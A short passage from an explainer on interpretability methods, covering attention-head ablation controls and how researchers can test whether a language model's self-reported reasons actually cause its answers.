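Removing more parts also makes the results harder to interpret. Rushing and Nanda warn that removals can put a model into states that no real input would produce, where it may behave erratically. Researchers therefore need to compare each joint removal with an equally large disturbance elsewhere. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues froze the eight heads their method ranked highest, which lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.90. Freezing eight random heads reduced it by 0.27 on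 average, but the size of the reduction varied a lot between runs.

Checking a self-report can be easier than searching a whole network, because the report gives researchers a candidate cause to test. They can remove the most likely alternative causes, such as a hint, and then test whether removing the stated reason changes the answer.
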